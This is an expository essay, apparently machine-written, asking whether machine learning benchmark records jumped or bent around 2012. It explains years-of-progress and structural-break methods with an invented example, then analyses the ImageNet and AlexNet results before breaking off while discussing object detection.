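# Did machine learning performance jump in the 2010s? The benchmark evidence for a discontinuity and for a smooth trend

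## The claim that machine learning jumped in the 2010s

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs work out rules from examples instead of following rules a programmer has written. For example, researchers can build a program that tells cats from dogs by giving it thousands of labelled photographs and using a procedure that adjusts its settings until its answers match the labels. The best published results on many tests of such programs improved much faster in the 2010s than in the 2000s, in tasks as different as naming the objects in photographs, transcribing speech, translating text and playing Go. Many accounts treat this as a sudden leap and date it to 2012. The same results might also fit faster progress without a leap, a continuation of the earlier trend, or turning points that came in different years for different tasks.

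Whether performance jumped matters to forecasters because they often predict future systems by extrapolating from past results. If benchmark records suddenly jumped above their earlier trend without warning, that method failed once and could fail again. Forecasters would have more reason to trust it if the trend was steady or changed pace gradually.

### Benchmarks and records

Researchers train a program on one part of their data, the training data, and score it on the rest, the test data, to find out whether it learned something general or only memorised its training examples. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this split the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on. A benchmark is a fixed task with test data and a scoring rule, so that different groups can compare their systems. The usual score is either accuracy, the share of test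 examples that a system gets right, or the error rate, the share that it gets wrong, so 95% accuracy is the same result as a 5% error rate. The record on a benchmark, also called the state of the art, is the best score published on it up to a given date.

A history of records includes only the best results, which can be far better than typical ones. MNIST, a benchmark from 1998, tests how well programs read digits that people wrote by hand. In the version most researchers use, a program learns from 60,000 images and is scored on another 10,000. *Datasets*, a textbook chapter on the history of such collections, reproduces the ranking of methods from February 1999. The best of the 28 entries had an error rate of 0.7%, half had error rates above 2.4%, and the worst got 12% wrong.

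A curve of record results can only improve or stay flat, and it moves in steps because it changes only when a new result beats the record. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) lists three possible causes of a flat stretch: methods have stopped improving, researchers have lost interest in the benchmark, or scores are close to the highest value the test allows. The steps are also hard to interpret. According to *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2024), the field publishes mainly best-case results and generally doesn't correct for how much tuning each group did, so a group can take the record because it spent more on the attempt.

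Benchmarks did not always have this authority. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt dates the first benchmarks to the late 1950s and their wide adoption to the late 1980s, and says they were hardly used in the 1970s. One pioneer, Bill Highleyman, set out many of the principles in a 1959 thesis on recognising handwritten characters, and shared his data with other researchers in the 1960s. The later revival of benchmarks owed a good deal to distrust of speech recognition research. In 1969 John R. Pierce, a research executive at Bell Labs, published a letter dismissing such research as the work of "mad inventors" and "untrustworthy engineers". According to Campolo's *State-of-the-Art* (2025), shared benchmarks eventually let speech researchers answer this distrust by showing a sceptical funder simple, measurable progress.

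DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, put this into practice in a 1986 speech programme. Its manager, Charles Wayne, enlisted the National Institute of Standards and Technology to build shared datasets and graded the programme by systems' scores on them. One of those datasets, TIMIT, first appeared as a prototype in December 1988. It holds about five hours of speech, with ten sentences from each of 630 speakers, and is split into training and test portions. *Datasets* quotes Kenneth Ward Church's recollection that researchers who had at first objected to two tests a year began to evaluate themselves every hour. In 1987 David Aha, a doctoral student at the University of California, Irvine, released a collection of datasets from many fields for anyone to download. Other researchers quickly adopted them because they could now compare their results with earlier ones on the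 same task.

Benchmarks are most reliable for ranking systems, but their scores transfer badly from one test set to another. *Datasets* describes how Benjamin Recht and three co-authors rebuilt the test sets of two image benchmarks using the original procedure, then ran a range of published systems on the new images. The systems kept almost the same order, but their accuracy dropped by as much as the field had gained in about five years. Anyone who compares an early result on one test set with a later result on another can therefore see a leap of several years where there was none, or miss a real one. A history of record scores has to compare results from the same test data under the same rules.

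### From hand-designed features to deep learning

Before the 2010s, machine learning usually relied on hand-designed features. A researcher decided which measurements of the raw data mattered, such as the edges in a photograph, and passed them to a fairly simple learning method. Text needed the most elaborate preparation. Leech and colleagues describe systems, common until 2018, that split a passage into sentences and words, reduced each word to its dictionary form, labelled the parts of speech and parsed the grammar, all before the final predictor received any input. Programmers had to write many of those components by hand.

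A neural network is a program made of simple connected units, each of which multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds them up and passes on a result. Training changes the weights to reduce errors. *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) describes an early example, the Perceptron, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed in 1957. It multiplied each point in a 20-by-20 image by a weight and put the image in one of two classes depending on whether the total was positive. After each mistake, it adjusted the weights slightly. Deep learning means training networks with many layers, in which each layer works on the output of the one before. Such a network learns its own features from raw pixels, sound or text, so nobody has to design them.

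Training of this kind takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. Graphics processors (GPUs), chips developed to draw three-dimensional scenes in computer games, turned out to suit it because they do many multiplications at once. Leech and colleagues say the cost of the relevant computations fell by a factor of trillions over fifty years. They call this an incomplete explanation, since many researchers had also believed that networks with several layers were too hard to train, or that large ones would inevitably fit the quirks of their training data. Benchmark results in the 1990s gave sceptics little reason to reconsider. In the 1999 MNIST ranking, the best neural network led the best support vector machine, a rival method that looks for the widest gap between two classes, by a tenth of a percentage point. *Datasets* gives close results like this as one reason interest in neural networks dwindled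 in the 1990s.

### The usual story

Most accounts of the jump focus on the 2012 ImageNet competition. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs released in 2009, attracted little notice for its first couple of years, according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*. In 2012 a team from the University of Toronto trained a neural network, AlexNet, on it and beat every other entry in the competition by a wide margin. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) calls AlexNet the "widely acknowledged starting point" of the move to deep learning and counts 2013 as the first year of the new era. The leap is supposed to have spread from photographs to other tasks. Entropic Thoughts' *What Does an AI Revolution Look Like?*, a blog post with plots of scores over time, gives the popular version, in which accuracy in detecting objects started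 to climb in 2012 or 2013 "after years of nothing", and speech and image recognition improved too.

That version mixes a claim about pace with a claim about level. Accuracy that starts to climb after years of standing still is a change of pace, but the same post also says that the one or two deep learning entries of 2012 scored far above the ceiling that older techniques seemed to have reached, which is a change of level. Researchers' opinions changed too, and accounts of the period easily confuse this with the change in scores. Andrew Gordon Wilson, a contributor to *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), recalls a stigma around deep learning that began to lift only after "striking results" on a benchmark that everyone understood. Researchers can change their minds within a year because of a fairly modest gain, so how quickly they did so is weak evidence of how large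 the gain was.

Sources also give different dates for the jump. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of problems in AI evaluation, cites work that dates the boom to around 2014, after which older methods such as support vector machines rapidly faded away. Leech and colleagues date the breakthrough in computer vision to 2010–2012 and the "liftoff" of deep learning as a whole to 2010–2016.

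### Four candidate answers

A jump is a sudden change in the level of a trend, larger than its past rate of change would produce in the same time. A bend is a change in the rate of progress with no sudden change in level. For example, if the error rate on a benchmark has been falling by one percentage point a year, a fall of eight points in one year followed by a return to one point a year is a jump. If it instead starts falling by three points every year, the change is a bend. A break is a jump, a bend, or both together. The question is whether the evidence shows a jump, a bend, a smooth trend with no break, or separate breaks in different years.

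Leech and colleagues come closest to asserting a jump. They write that engineering improvements, together with cheaper computation and more data, produced "a qualitative leap in capabilities". They don't quantify the leap, and the many small advances in training technique they describe could equally have produced a steep bend. AI Impacts, a research group that looks for sudden advances in the history of technology, published a numerical estimate in its 2020 case study, *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*. It estimates that AlexNet represented three, four or six years of progress at the earlier rate, depending on how the error is expressed, and so finds no jump of more than ten years, the size the group was looking for. Six years of progress in one year would still be a jump under the definition above, though a smaller one than the usual account suggests. The estimate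 also relies on only two earlier years of competition results, too few to establish the shape of the earlier trend.

The clearest bend is in training compute, an input to machine learning measured as the number of arithmetic operations used to train a system. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) estimated it for 123 milestone systems in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*. Training compute doubled about every 21 months before 2010 and about every six months afterwards, with "no noticeable discontinuities" at the transition. Starting the new period in 2012 instead of 2010 made almost no difference to the result. These figures don't show whether performance followed the same pattern, because doubling a system's compute does not necessarily halve its errors.

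The best support for a smooth trend comes from Ott and colleagues, who sorted 1,079 curves of record results on image and text benchmarks by shape. The largest group, 460 curves, showed continuous growth. Another 378 came close to their final level early and then flattened out, and 241 stayed flat for a time before a burst. Their example of continuous growth is ImageNet, the benchmark central to the usual account of a jump. This support is limited because the number of benchmarks in their data starts to rise only in 2013. Most of the curves will therefore begin after the suspected break, and a smooth climb from 2013 onwards is to be expected whether or not a jump came before it.

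Campolo argues that benchmarking itself favours an orderly series of small gains, because researchers compete to improve on the current record and design a harder test when the old one has no room left. Hardt and Recht see another kind of continuity, in that machine learning today is surprisingly close to the pattern classification of the 1960s, but they also describe "massive leaps" in language processing and translation. None of them argues that performance followed an unbroken trend from the 2000s through the 2010s, and such a trend is perhaps best treated as the default against which to test the other answers.

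Separate breaks would make sense given how the field was organised. Leech and colleagues describe researchers in 2012 as split into separate communities for images, text, speech and other inputs, each with its own methods and conferences. Deep learning took over computer vision first, then the representation of words, then reinforcement learning (in which a program learns by trial and reward), then machine translation and then speech. Ott and colleagues find a similar gap between images and text. They measured each new record as a share of the total gain between the first and last results on its benchmark. If accuracy rose from 50% to 60% and then to 90%, the two gains would count as a quarter and three quarters. Work on image classification was intense from 2013, while gains on text stayed modest until 2018, and the large ones clustered slightly in 2018 and 2019.

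Speech is harder to place. Entropic Thoughts describes it as improving just after object detection, whereas Leech and colleagues put it last in their sequence. They may be dating different events, since scores need not have begun to climb in the same year that deep learning became the dominant method.

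## How to measure a jump and date a break

A researcher who suspects a break in a series of records can calculate how many years early one result came, or fit lines to the whole series and look for where they separate or change direction. Even with the same seven numbers, the first method can show a jump that the second does not.

### Counting years of progress

The years-of-progress measure comes from AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the guide to the project that produced the AlexNet estimate. The researchers first estimate how fast a record was improving before the new result. They divide the new gain by that rate to find how many years it would have taken, then subtract the years that passed. In their example, a record stands at 600 units and has been growing by two units a year. Five years later, a new development takes it to 800. The 200-unit gain would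 have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the result came 95 years early.

AI Impacts calls a jump of at least ten years "substantial" and one of at least 100 years "large", so the example is just short of large. Subtracting the elapsed time keeps a delayed catch-up from counting as a jump. If a record stood still for a century and then made up exactly the progress expected in that time, the jump would measure zero.

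The difficult part is estimating the earlier rate. The researchers assume linear or exponential growth unless the results clearly follow another shape, and lean towards exponential growth when in doubt. They take the average rate between the first and last results of their chosen period, and require at least two earlier results. If two results in a row come far ahead of the trend, they conclude that a faster period has begun and measure later results against the faster rate. Finally, a researcher judges whether each jump is "robust", meaning that the earlier results formed a clear enough trend for the new one to depart from. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), the project's running summary, lists 88 jumps of ten years or more, of which only 20 were judged robust.

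An invented benchmark shows how the measure works on error rates. Suppose its record changes every two years as follows.

| | 2004 | 2006 | 2008 | 2010 | 2012 | 2014 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate (%) | 40 | 36 | 33 | 30 | 20 | 13 | 9 |
| Natural log of the error rate | 3.69 | 3.58 | 3.50 | 3.40 | 3.00 | 2.56 | 2.20 |

On a log scale, equal percentage falls are equal steps, so a fall from 40% to 20% is the same size as a fall from 20% to 10%. Between 2004 and 2010 the log fell by 0.288, or about 0.048 a year. Over the next two years it fell by 0.405, which would have taken about 8.5 years at the old rate, so the 2012 result came about 6.5 years early. That is a jump, though below the ten-year threshold.

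### Fitting lines with a break

The years-of-progress measure for 2012 takes no account of 2014 and 2016. It would still give 6.5 years if errors had gone back to falling at the old rate after 2012, and it would give the same answer if they had kept falling at the new one. A regression, which fits an equation to all the results at once, can use the later years to separate a jump from a bend:

log y = a + b·t + c·max(0, t − τ) + d·[t ≥ τ]

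Here y is the error rate, t is the year and τ (tau) is the break date. The first two terms describe the pre-trend, where a is its level and b is its yearly change. max(0, t − τ) is zero until the break and then equals the number of years since, so c is the change in slope, or the bend. The square bracket is 0 before the break date and 1 from then on, so d is the sudden change in level, or the jump. Because y is an error rate, negative values of c and d mean improvement.

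For each plausible τ, the researcher chooses a, b, c and d to minimize the sum of squared gaps between the results and the fitted lines, then keeps the date with the smallest sum. *Structural Breaks*, a set of lectures by Hansen (2012), recommends plotting the sum against the date. A sharp V points to a strong break at a well-defined time, while a shallow dip suggests a weak break or none.

Adding a jump or a bend to the equation never makes the fit worse, so a comparison between simple and complicated versions needs a penalty for each extra term. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) supplies one:

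BIC = n·ln(S/n) + k·ln(n)

S is the sum of squared gaps, n is the number of results and k is the number of quantities the researcher has to estimate. The researcher chooses the version with the lowest BIC. In its work on training compute, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, uses BIC to date the break and to choose between a single line, a bend, a jump and a smooth acceleration. It also rejects any break date that leaves fewer than ten results on either side.

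The invented series is far too short to pass that rule, but it shows how a badly chosen τ can produce a jump. A line through the logs of the first four results and another through the last three meet at about 2009.9. Errors fall by about 4.6% a year along the first line and 18% a year along the second. With τ at the meeting point, there is no gap between the lines, so d is zero and the series has a bend in 2010 but no jump. If the researcher puts τ at 2012 instead, the first line gives an error rate of 27.2% for that year and the second gives 19.8%, so the series has a jump of about a quarter of the error rate as well as a bend.

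Both descriptions fit the seven results almost equally well. The bend alone has a BIC better by only about 1.2 points, because it needs one fewer parameter, and statisticians usually treat that difference as negligible. A result from 2011 would distinguish the two descriptions much better, because the error rate that year should have been about 24% if progress bent in 2010 and nearly 29% if it jumped in 2012.

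Sparse results can therefore make a bend look like a jump, and wider gaps make the apparent jump larger. If nobody had entered the invented benchmark in 2012, the 2014 result would have come more than 13 years early. AI Impacts would have called that jump substantial, even though the underlying progress would have been the same.

### Acceleration without a break

Progress can also speed up gradually, with no break date. The usual model is hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises with the level. In its simplest form, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. On a log scale, exponential growth is a straight line, while hyperbolic growth curves upwards throughout. Two straight lines fit such a curve better than one, so anyone who fits two will find a bend. The date of that bend will depend partly on which years the data cover.

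Ship sizes show how much the assumed shape of a trend can affect the jumps measured against it. AI Impacts examined the Royal Navy's largest class of sailing warships from 1637 to 1876. Under its usual linear or exponential assumptions, tonnage jumped more than ten years ahead of trend eleven times and displacement did so six times. Under a hyperbolic trend, neither did. The *Great Eastern*, a giant civilian steamship, came about 400 years early on the exponential trend and 11 or 13 years early on the hyperbolic one. A flexible curve can also fit data that contain real jumps, so a good hyperbolic fit doesn't prove that progress was gradual.

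A smooth curve fits the invented series less well than two lines that meet in 2010. The best-fitting curve whose yearly percentage fall grows steadily puts the 2010 error rate at about 27% instead of 30%, while the two lines miss every result by less than half a percentage point. Real records rarely follow two lines so closely, and more scatter makes a smooth curve much harder to rule out.

### Why searching for a date invalidates the usual tests

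The Chow test, a standard test for a break, assumes that the researcher knew the date in advance. It measures how much better separate lines before and after that date fit the data than a single line does, and how likely an improvement that large would be if there were no break. A researcher who tries every date and reports the largest result will often find an apparently significant break in a series that has none, because testing more dates makes a large result more likely by chance.

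Andrews (1993), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, worked out how large the best result has to be. The ordinary theory fails because the break date, τ, has no true value in a series without a break. Andrews (2003) published a correction with more accurate thresholds. For a test of two quantities, such as c and d together, the test statistic must exceed 5.97 at the 5% level if the only candidate date is the middle of the series, and 11.72 if the search covers the middle 70% of the series. A statistic of 8 would therefore pass if the researcher had fixed the date beforehand, but not if the researcher had searched for it.

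Even these thresholds can be too low. Hansen tested a forecasting model of US gross domestic product (GDP) on quarterly data from 1960 to 2011 and got a statistic of 27. Under Andrews's theory, a value that large has a 0.8% chance of occurring without a break. Hansen then simulated many series with no break, searched each for its best break date, and got a statistic at least as large in 10.6% of them. A benchmark with ten or twenty records has far less data than his 50 years of quarterly figures. The theory also assumes that the explanatory variables keep a stable distribution over time, which the calendar year doesn't, so simulation is the safer choice for a fitted trend.

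Choosing a date by eye is also a search. Someone who tests for a break in 2012 because the graph drops there, or because AlexNet made that year famous, has already looked at the results and should use the stricter threshold. A date from outside the series, such as the year a cheaper chip went on sale, doesn't need the stricter threshold.

A series may also have several breaks. *Estimating and Testing Linear Models with Multiple Structural Changes* (Bai and Perron, 1998) presents tests for the number of breaks. A common shortcut is to find the strongest break, split the series there and search each part again. *Structural Breaks in Time Series* (Casini and Perron, 2018), a review of these methods, cites later work showing that the shortcut can fail for breaks in a linear trend, the case that matters for benchmark records. Estimating all the dates together avoids the problem, and an efficient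 algorithm makes this quick even for long series.

### How precisely a break can be dated

A best-fitting break date means little without a range around it. Many researchers estimate that range with the bootstrap. They draw results at random from the original data, allowing repeats, until they have a new sample of the same size, then fit the break again. Epoch AI does this 1,000 times and takes the interval from the spread of the fitted dates. The interval can be very wide. For a possible bend in the training compute of notable models, it ran from November 2013 to October 2023.

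According to *Change-point in stochastic design regression and the bootstrap* (2011), standard versions of the bootstrap fail to give valid intervals for the date of a jump. *Estimation, inference and model selection for jump regression models* (2026) derives an interval designed for this purpose. Its width depends on the size of the jump relative to the scatter and on the number of observations close to the jump. Benchmark records tend to have few observations that close, since a contest with one winner a year gives one observation a year.

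Methods for estimating the range of possible dates for a break can disagree widely, even when the break is strong. Hansen dated a change in how much US GDP fluctuated to 1983. The conventional confidence interval covered only the second to fourth quarters of that year, while a more cautious method gave late 1980 to late 1993. Casini and Perron report that the conventional interval misses the true date too often when breaks are small, and that the cautious one can cover the whole sample. For most benchmarks, the records probably can't date a break more precisely than "in the early 2010s", even if a regression gives a specific year.

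### What can mislead

Whether a jump passes the threshold can depend on the scale alone. In the invented series, the 2012 result came four years early if progress is measured in percentage points and 6.5 years early in logs. It came exactly ten years early if progress is measured by the average number of examples per mistake, which is the reciprocal of the error rate. AlexNet's figures of three, four or six years come from the same three scales. AI Impacts considers percentage points the least plausible, because cutting the error rate from 50% to 49% should be easier than cutting it from 2% to 1%. That is a good reason to prefer logs or reciprocals, but it doesn't show which of the two is better.

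The choice of what to measure can matter as much as the choice of scale. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) used eight research tasks to test how well 20 language models design experiments. When scores measured how much computing time a model saved in matching a human expert, leading models' scores doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every three months afterwards. Scores based only on the final results of the same runs doubled every 14.6 months throughout.

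Scores also have floors and ceilings. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) models a benchmark score as an S-shaped function of the difference between a system's capability and the test's difficulty. On such a curve, steady gains in capability might produce accuracies of 2%, 5%, 12%, 27% and 50%, which a reader could easily mistake for a breakthrough around the fourth result. Plotting errors on a log scale doesn't remove the bend, because the error rates of 98%, 95%, 88%, 73% and 50% fall by a larger proportion each time. Near the ceiling, accuracy flattens instead, so a real acceleration in capability may barely show.

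If the S-curve has the form that Ho and colleagues assume, using the logarithm of the ratio of errors to correct answers removes this distortion. On that scale, the jump in the invented series shrinks to 5.3 years. The bend remains, but the rate after it is about three times the earlier one, compared with about four times in logs of the error rate, so part of the bend's apparent size came from the scale. The correction also has to account for the test's actual lower and upper limits, because guessing scores about 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options, and wrong labels can hold even a perfect system below 100%.

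When the pre-trend is short, one earlier result can determine the size of the jump. Suppose the invented benchmark had started in 2008. Its two earlier results, 33% and 30%, would still give a jump of 6.5 years. If the 2008 record had been 31% instead of 33%, the jump would be almost 23 years. Two results also always lie exactly on a line, so they can't show how far results normally scatter around it.

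If a benchmark's test set or scoring rule changes in the year of a suspected break, the regression counts any resulting difference in scores as part of d. *Are We Learning Yet?* (Liao, Taori and colleagues, 2021), a review of 107 papers on flawed evaluations, gives an example from machine translation. The standard score, BLEU, compares a system's output with human translations. Choices about details such as capital letters could move it by as much as 1.8 points, while the top two systems on one benchmark were 0.14 points apart. Small test sets also add random error. With 1,000 examples and an error rate of 20%, chance can easily move the result by two percentage points in either direction.

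Another suspected problem is that the winning system might suit the test examples unusually well, because researchers choose between methods by scoring them repeatedly on the same examples. Liao and colleagues report that studies of several popular benchmarks found little or no such effect, even after a decade of reuse.

A system trained on ten times as many labelled photographs may really be better, but its record reflects the data as well as the method. A history of methods should therefore compare results obtained with the same permitted training data. Larger collections may also contain some of the test examples. Liao and colleagues cite a study of CIFAR-100, a set of small labelled images, which found that 10% of the test images had duplicates in the training set. Removing the duplicates lowered systems' performance by up to a relative 14%.

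Weak baselines make the pre-trend look worse than it was, because researchers often tune older methods less carefully than their own. In 2018 a collection of small changes to training raised the ImageNet accuracy of ResNet-50, an existing image network, by four percentage points and put it ahead of some newer designs. In one comparison of methods for information retrieval, the task of finding relevant documents, a non-neural method from 2004 beat every neural approach developed up to 2019. Records partly protect against this, since any group can enter a well-tuned older method, but only if someone does.

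The choice of cases can mislead even when every measurement is correct. AI Impacts found its examples partly by asking people for technologies that had advanced suddenly, so it treats the share of them with jumps as a loose upper bound on the share among similar technologies. Choosing benchmarks from the 2010s carries the same risk, since people still discuss ImageNet in large part because of its 2012 result. Andrews's thresholds correct for a search over dates within one series but not for a search over benchmarks. Someone who tests 20 unrelated series at the 5% level, when none of them has a break, should expect to find one false break on average.

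## Recognising objects in photographs

The ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge, the competition that AlexNet won in 2012, ran every year from 2010 to 2017. Its best-known task was to name the object in a photograph. The organisers gave each team about 1.2 million training photographs, each with one of 1,000 category labels such as "steel drum", and withheld the labels of the test photographs. Under the scoring measure, called the top-five error, a program could offer up to five categories for each test photograph and made an error only if none matched the label. ImageNet (2012) explained in its rules that a photograph may contain several objects although its label names only one, and that a program should not be penalised for identifying the others.

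### The winning scores

*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) gives the winning entries' error rates for 2010 to 2014. *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC) 2017* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2017) continues the series to the last contest and counts the entries across all its tasks.

| Year | Lowest top-five error (%) | Fall from the year before (%) | Entries, all tasks |
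|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2 | – | 35 |
| 2011 | 25.8 | 9 | 15 |
| 2012 | 16.4 | 36 | 29 |
| 2013 | 11.7 | 29 | 81 |
| 2014 | 6.7 | 43 | 123 |
| 2015 | 3.57 | 47 | 157 |
| 2016 | 2.99 | 16 | 172 |
| 2017 | 2.25 | 25 | 115 |

AlexNet achieved the 2012 score on a test set of 100,000 photographs, so chance could move the score by only about 0.2 percentage points in either direction.

A more serious worry is that the test changed at the same time as the suspected break. The organisers replaced some of the categories in both 2011 and 2012, and the data stayed the same only from 2012 onwards (ImageNet 2016). However, the other 2012 entries suggest that the new categories were not much easier. The best of them had an error of 26.2%, slightly worse than the 2011 record, although the older methods had had another year to improve.

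### How AlexNet differed from the other entries

ISI, a University of Tokyo team that used hand-designed features, came second in the ImageNet (2012) results. Its program described many small patches of each photograph by fixed measurements, such as the directions of their edges (a method called SIFT), their texture and their colours. It then condensed the patches into a Fisher vector, a long list of numbers that records how the photograph's patches differ from typical ones. A simple classifier for each kind of measurement scored the 1,000 categories, and the program added up the scores.

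A team from Oxford and a joint team from Xerox and the French research institute INRIA also relied on Fisher vectors and came within a percentage point of ISI, at 27.0% and 27.1%. ISI's four entries combined the measurements in different ways and ranged from 26.2% to 27.0%. By then, careful adjustment of this approach was improving results by fractions of a percentage point.

AlexNet, built by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto, was a convolutional network that worked from raw pixels. In such a network, small filters slide across the image and respond to the same pattern wherever it appears. The first filters pick up edges and patches of colour, and later layers combine their outputs into larger patterns. AlexNet had five convolutional layers, followed by three in which every unit connects to every unit of the layer before. The last layer produced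 a probability for each of the 1,000 categories. Training adjusted 60 million weights and took about a week on two GPUs.

Little of this design was new. Researchers had built small convolutional networks since the 1980s and had trained them on GPUs since 2006. Most of the Toronto team's choices made it practical to train a much larger one. Its units passed positive inputs on unchanged and blocked negative ones, which speeds up learning because the output doesn't level off as the input grows. The team also used dropout, a recent technique at the time, which switches off a random set of units at each training step so that the network can't rely on a few of them and memorise the training photographs. They cropped and mirrored the photographs to create extra examples.

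AlexNet has two scores from 2012. The average of five networks trained only on the contest's photographs had an error of 16.4%. Adding two networks first trained on a larger ImageNet collection, with about 15 million photographs in 22,000 categories, reduced the error to 15.3%. Popular accounts often compare 15.3% with the runner-up's 26.2%, but 16.4% is the fairer comparison because every team had the contest's photographs. In its analysis of the 2012 results, the ImageNet team found that AlexNet beat the runner-up in nearly all categories, so its lead of nearly ten points did not come from a few easy ones.

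Benchmark records depend on which teams enter. Only one of the six teams in this task entered a deep network. No team entered one in another of that year's tasks, telling dog breeds apart, and systems using hand-designed features took every place.

### How many years early

AI Impacts used only the first three contests to estimate that AlexNet was three, four or six years ahead of trend, depending on the scale. The error rate fell by 28.2 − 25.8 = 2.4 percentage points from 2010 to 2011, and AlexNet lowered it by another 25.8 − 16.4 = 9.4 points the next year. At the earlier rate, that gain would have taken 9.4 ÷ 2.4 = 3.9 years instead of one, so AlexNet came 2.9 years early. The same calculation on the other two scales gives the larger estimates.

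| Scale | Gain, 2010 to 2011 | Gain, 2011 to 2012 | Years early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate, in percentage points | 2.4 | 9.4 | 2.9 |
| Natural log of the error rate | 0.089 | 0.453 | 4.1 |
| Photographs per mistake (the reciprocal) | 0.33 | 2.22 | 5.7 |

The size of the jump depends on one earlier gain. If the 2010 winner had done better or worse and the next two records had stayed the same, the size would have changed as follows.

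| 2010 record (%) | Gain, 2010 to 2011 (points) | Years early, percentage points | Years early, log | Years early, reciprocal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30.6 | 4.8 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| 28.2 (actual) | 2.4 | 2.9 | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| 27.0 | 1.2 | 6.8 | 9.0 | 11.9 |
| 26.4 | 0.6 | 14.7 | 18.7 | 24.2 |

If the earlier gain had been half as large, the jump would be more than twice as big on every scale and would pass AI Impacts' ten-year threshold on the reciprocal scale. If the gain had been a quarter as large, the jump would pass the threshold on all three scales. It is quite possible that the gain could have differed this much, since the contest drew 15 entries in 2011 and a single strong team could have moved the record by a point or two.

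The Toronto team also tested AlexNet on the test photographs from the 2010 contest, which avoids the problem of changing categories. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton report in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that AlexNet had an error of 17.0%, compared with 28.2% for the 2010 winner and 25.7% for a method published in 2011 that used SIFT and Fisher vectors. Based on these three results, AlexNet was 2.5 years ahead of the trend if progress is measured in percentage points of error, 3.5 years if it is measured by the logarithm of the error, and 4.8 years if it is measured by the reciprocal. These estimates are a little lower than those from the contest records, partly because the 17.0% came from one network and the contest score from an average of five.

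Other evidence on the earlier rate is mixed. The University of Amsterdam's team said its 2012 system had an error about 8% lower than its 2011 system on a set of practice photographs. If this means 8% in relative terms, it nearly matches the 9% fall in the record between 2010 and 2011, so the older approach was perhaps still improving at its earlier pace. The runner-up's score suggests slower progress. The error of hand-designed systems fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 26.2% in 2012, an average of one percentage point a year, which would make AlexNet's lead over ISI equal to almost ten years of their progress. That comparison is rough because the categories changed, and the results on the 2010 photographs deserve more weight. An advance of about three to five years seems the most reasonable estimate, though there is a real chance that a longer record of earlier results would have made it larger.

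### A jump or the start of faster progress

The record error rate fell by 29%, 43% and 47% in the three contests after AlexNet, so the 36% fall in 2012 does not stand out. If AlexNet had been a one-off jump, the annual fall should have returned to about 9% afterwards.

A straight line fitted to the logs of the six record error rates from 2012 to 2017 shows error falling by 34% a year. Extended back to 2011, the line gives an error of 24.2%, close to the actual 25.8%, so a regression that puts the break in 2011 shows a large bend and almost no jump. With the break in 2012, the same regression also shows a large jump, because the earlier trend predicts an error of 23.6% for that year and the later line gives 16.0%. Even without the slow final years, a line through the 2012 to 2015 records meets the earlier trend between the 2011 and 2012 contests, which again leaves a bend with no jump. The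 contest took place once a year, so it has no results from between those dates that could distinguish a jump from a bend.

A gradual overtaking would also produce a bend. If hand-designed systems were improving slowly and neural networks quickly, the record would start falling faster once networks took the lead, provided someone entered a network every year. If nobody entered one until networks were well ahead, the record would drop all at once, even though neither method had improved suddenly.

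Networks were improving on smaller tasks before 2012. Dan Cireşan and colleagues at IDSIA, a Swiss research institute, were among the first to train large networks on GPUs. *databases for AI*, an online list of published results, gives errors on the MNIST digits of 0.35% for their 2010 network and 0.23% for their 2012 one. The best method in the 1999 ranking had an error of 0.7%, so the error halved in eleven years and then fell by another third in two. On a test of 10,000 images, that last step is only 12 fewer mistakes (23 instead of 35), and luck could account for part of it.

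The 2010 network had no convolutions and relied on six layers, distorted copies of the training digits and a GPU. In 2011 the group built a convolutional network that ran 60 times faster on a GPU than on an ordinary processor. Between May 2011 and September 2012 its networks won four image competitions, including one on traffic signs. AlexNet's inventors called one of these earlier networks "somewhat similar" to their own.

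Digits and traffic signs are far easier to recognise than the objects in ImageNet, because each small image shows one object and there are only ten kinds of digit and a few dozen kinds of sign. Success on them doesn't show how a network would have scored in the 2011 ImageNet contest, but it makes it unlikely that the ability behind AlexNet appeared within a single year. It also gives the bend more support than the ImageNet records can provide alone.

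The faster pace after 2012 is probably also partly due to the number of entries, which rose from 29 in 2012 to 157 in 2015, so the record became the best of many more attempts. The leaders also drew closer together. In ImageNet's 2015 results, the winning team, MSRA from Microsoft, had an error of 3.567% and the next team 3.581%, a difference of 14 photographs in 100,000. In ImageNet's 2016 results, three teams finished within about 0.05 percentage points of one another. By then several groups were reaching similar scores with similar methods, whereas in 2012 one team had been almost ten points ahead of five others.

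### Finding objects as well as naming them

The PASCAL VOC contest began in 2005, before ImageNet, and became the standard test of object detection. The program has to find every object of certain kinds in a photograph and draw a box around each one. The usual score, mean average precision, is high only if the program finds most of the objects and makes few false detections.

Deformable part models were a leading method on PASCAL VOC around 2010. Each model has a rough template for the whole object and smaller templates for its parts, such as the wheels of a car. The parts can shift a little from their expected positions, although this lowers the score, so the model can still recognise a car from a slightly different angle. These models made slow gains on PASCAL VOC before Ross Girshick and colleagues introduced R-CNN in 2014 and clearly beat them on the same test images. R-CNN marks out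 many regions that might contain an object, passes each through a convolutional network like AlexNet, and classifies the resulting features.

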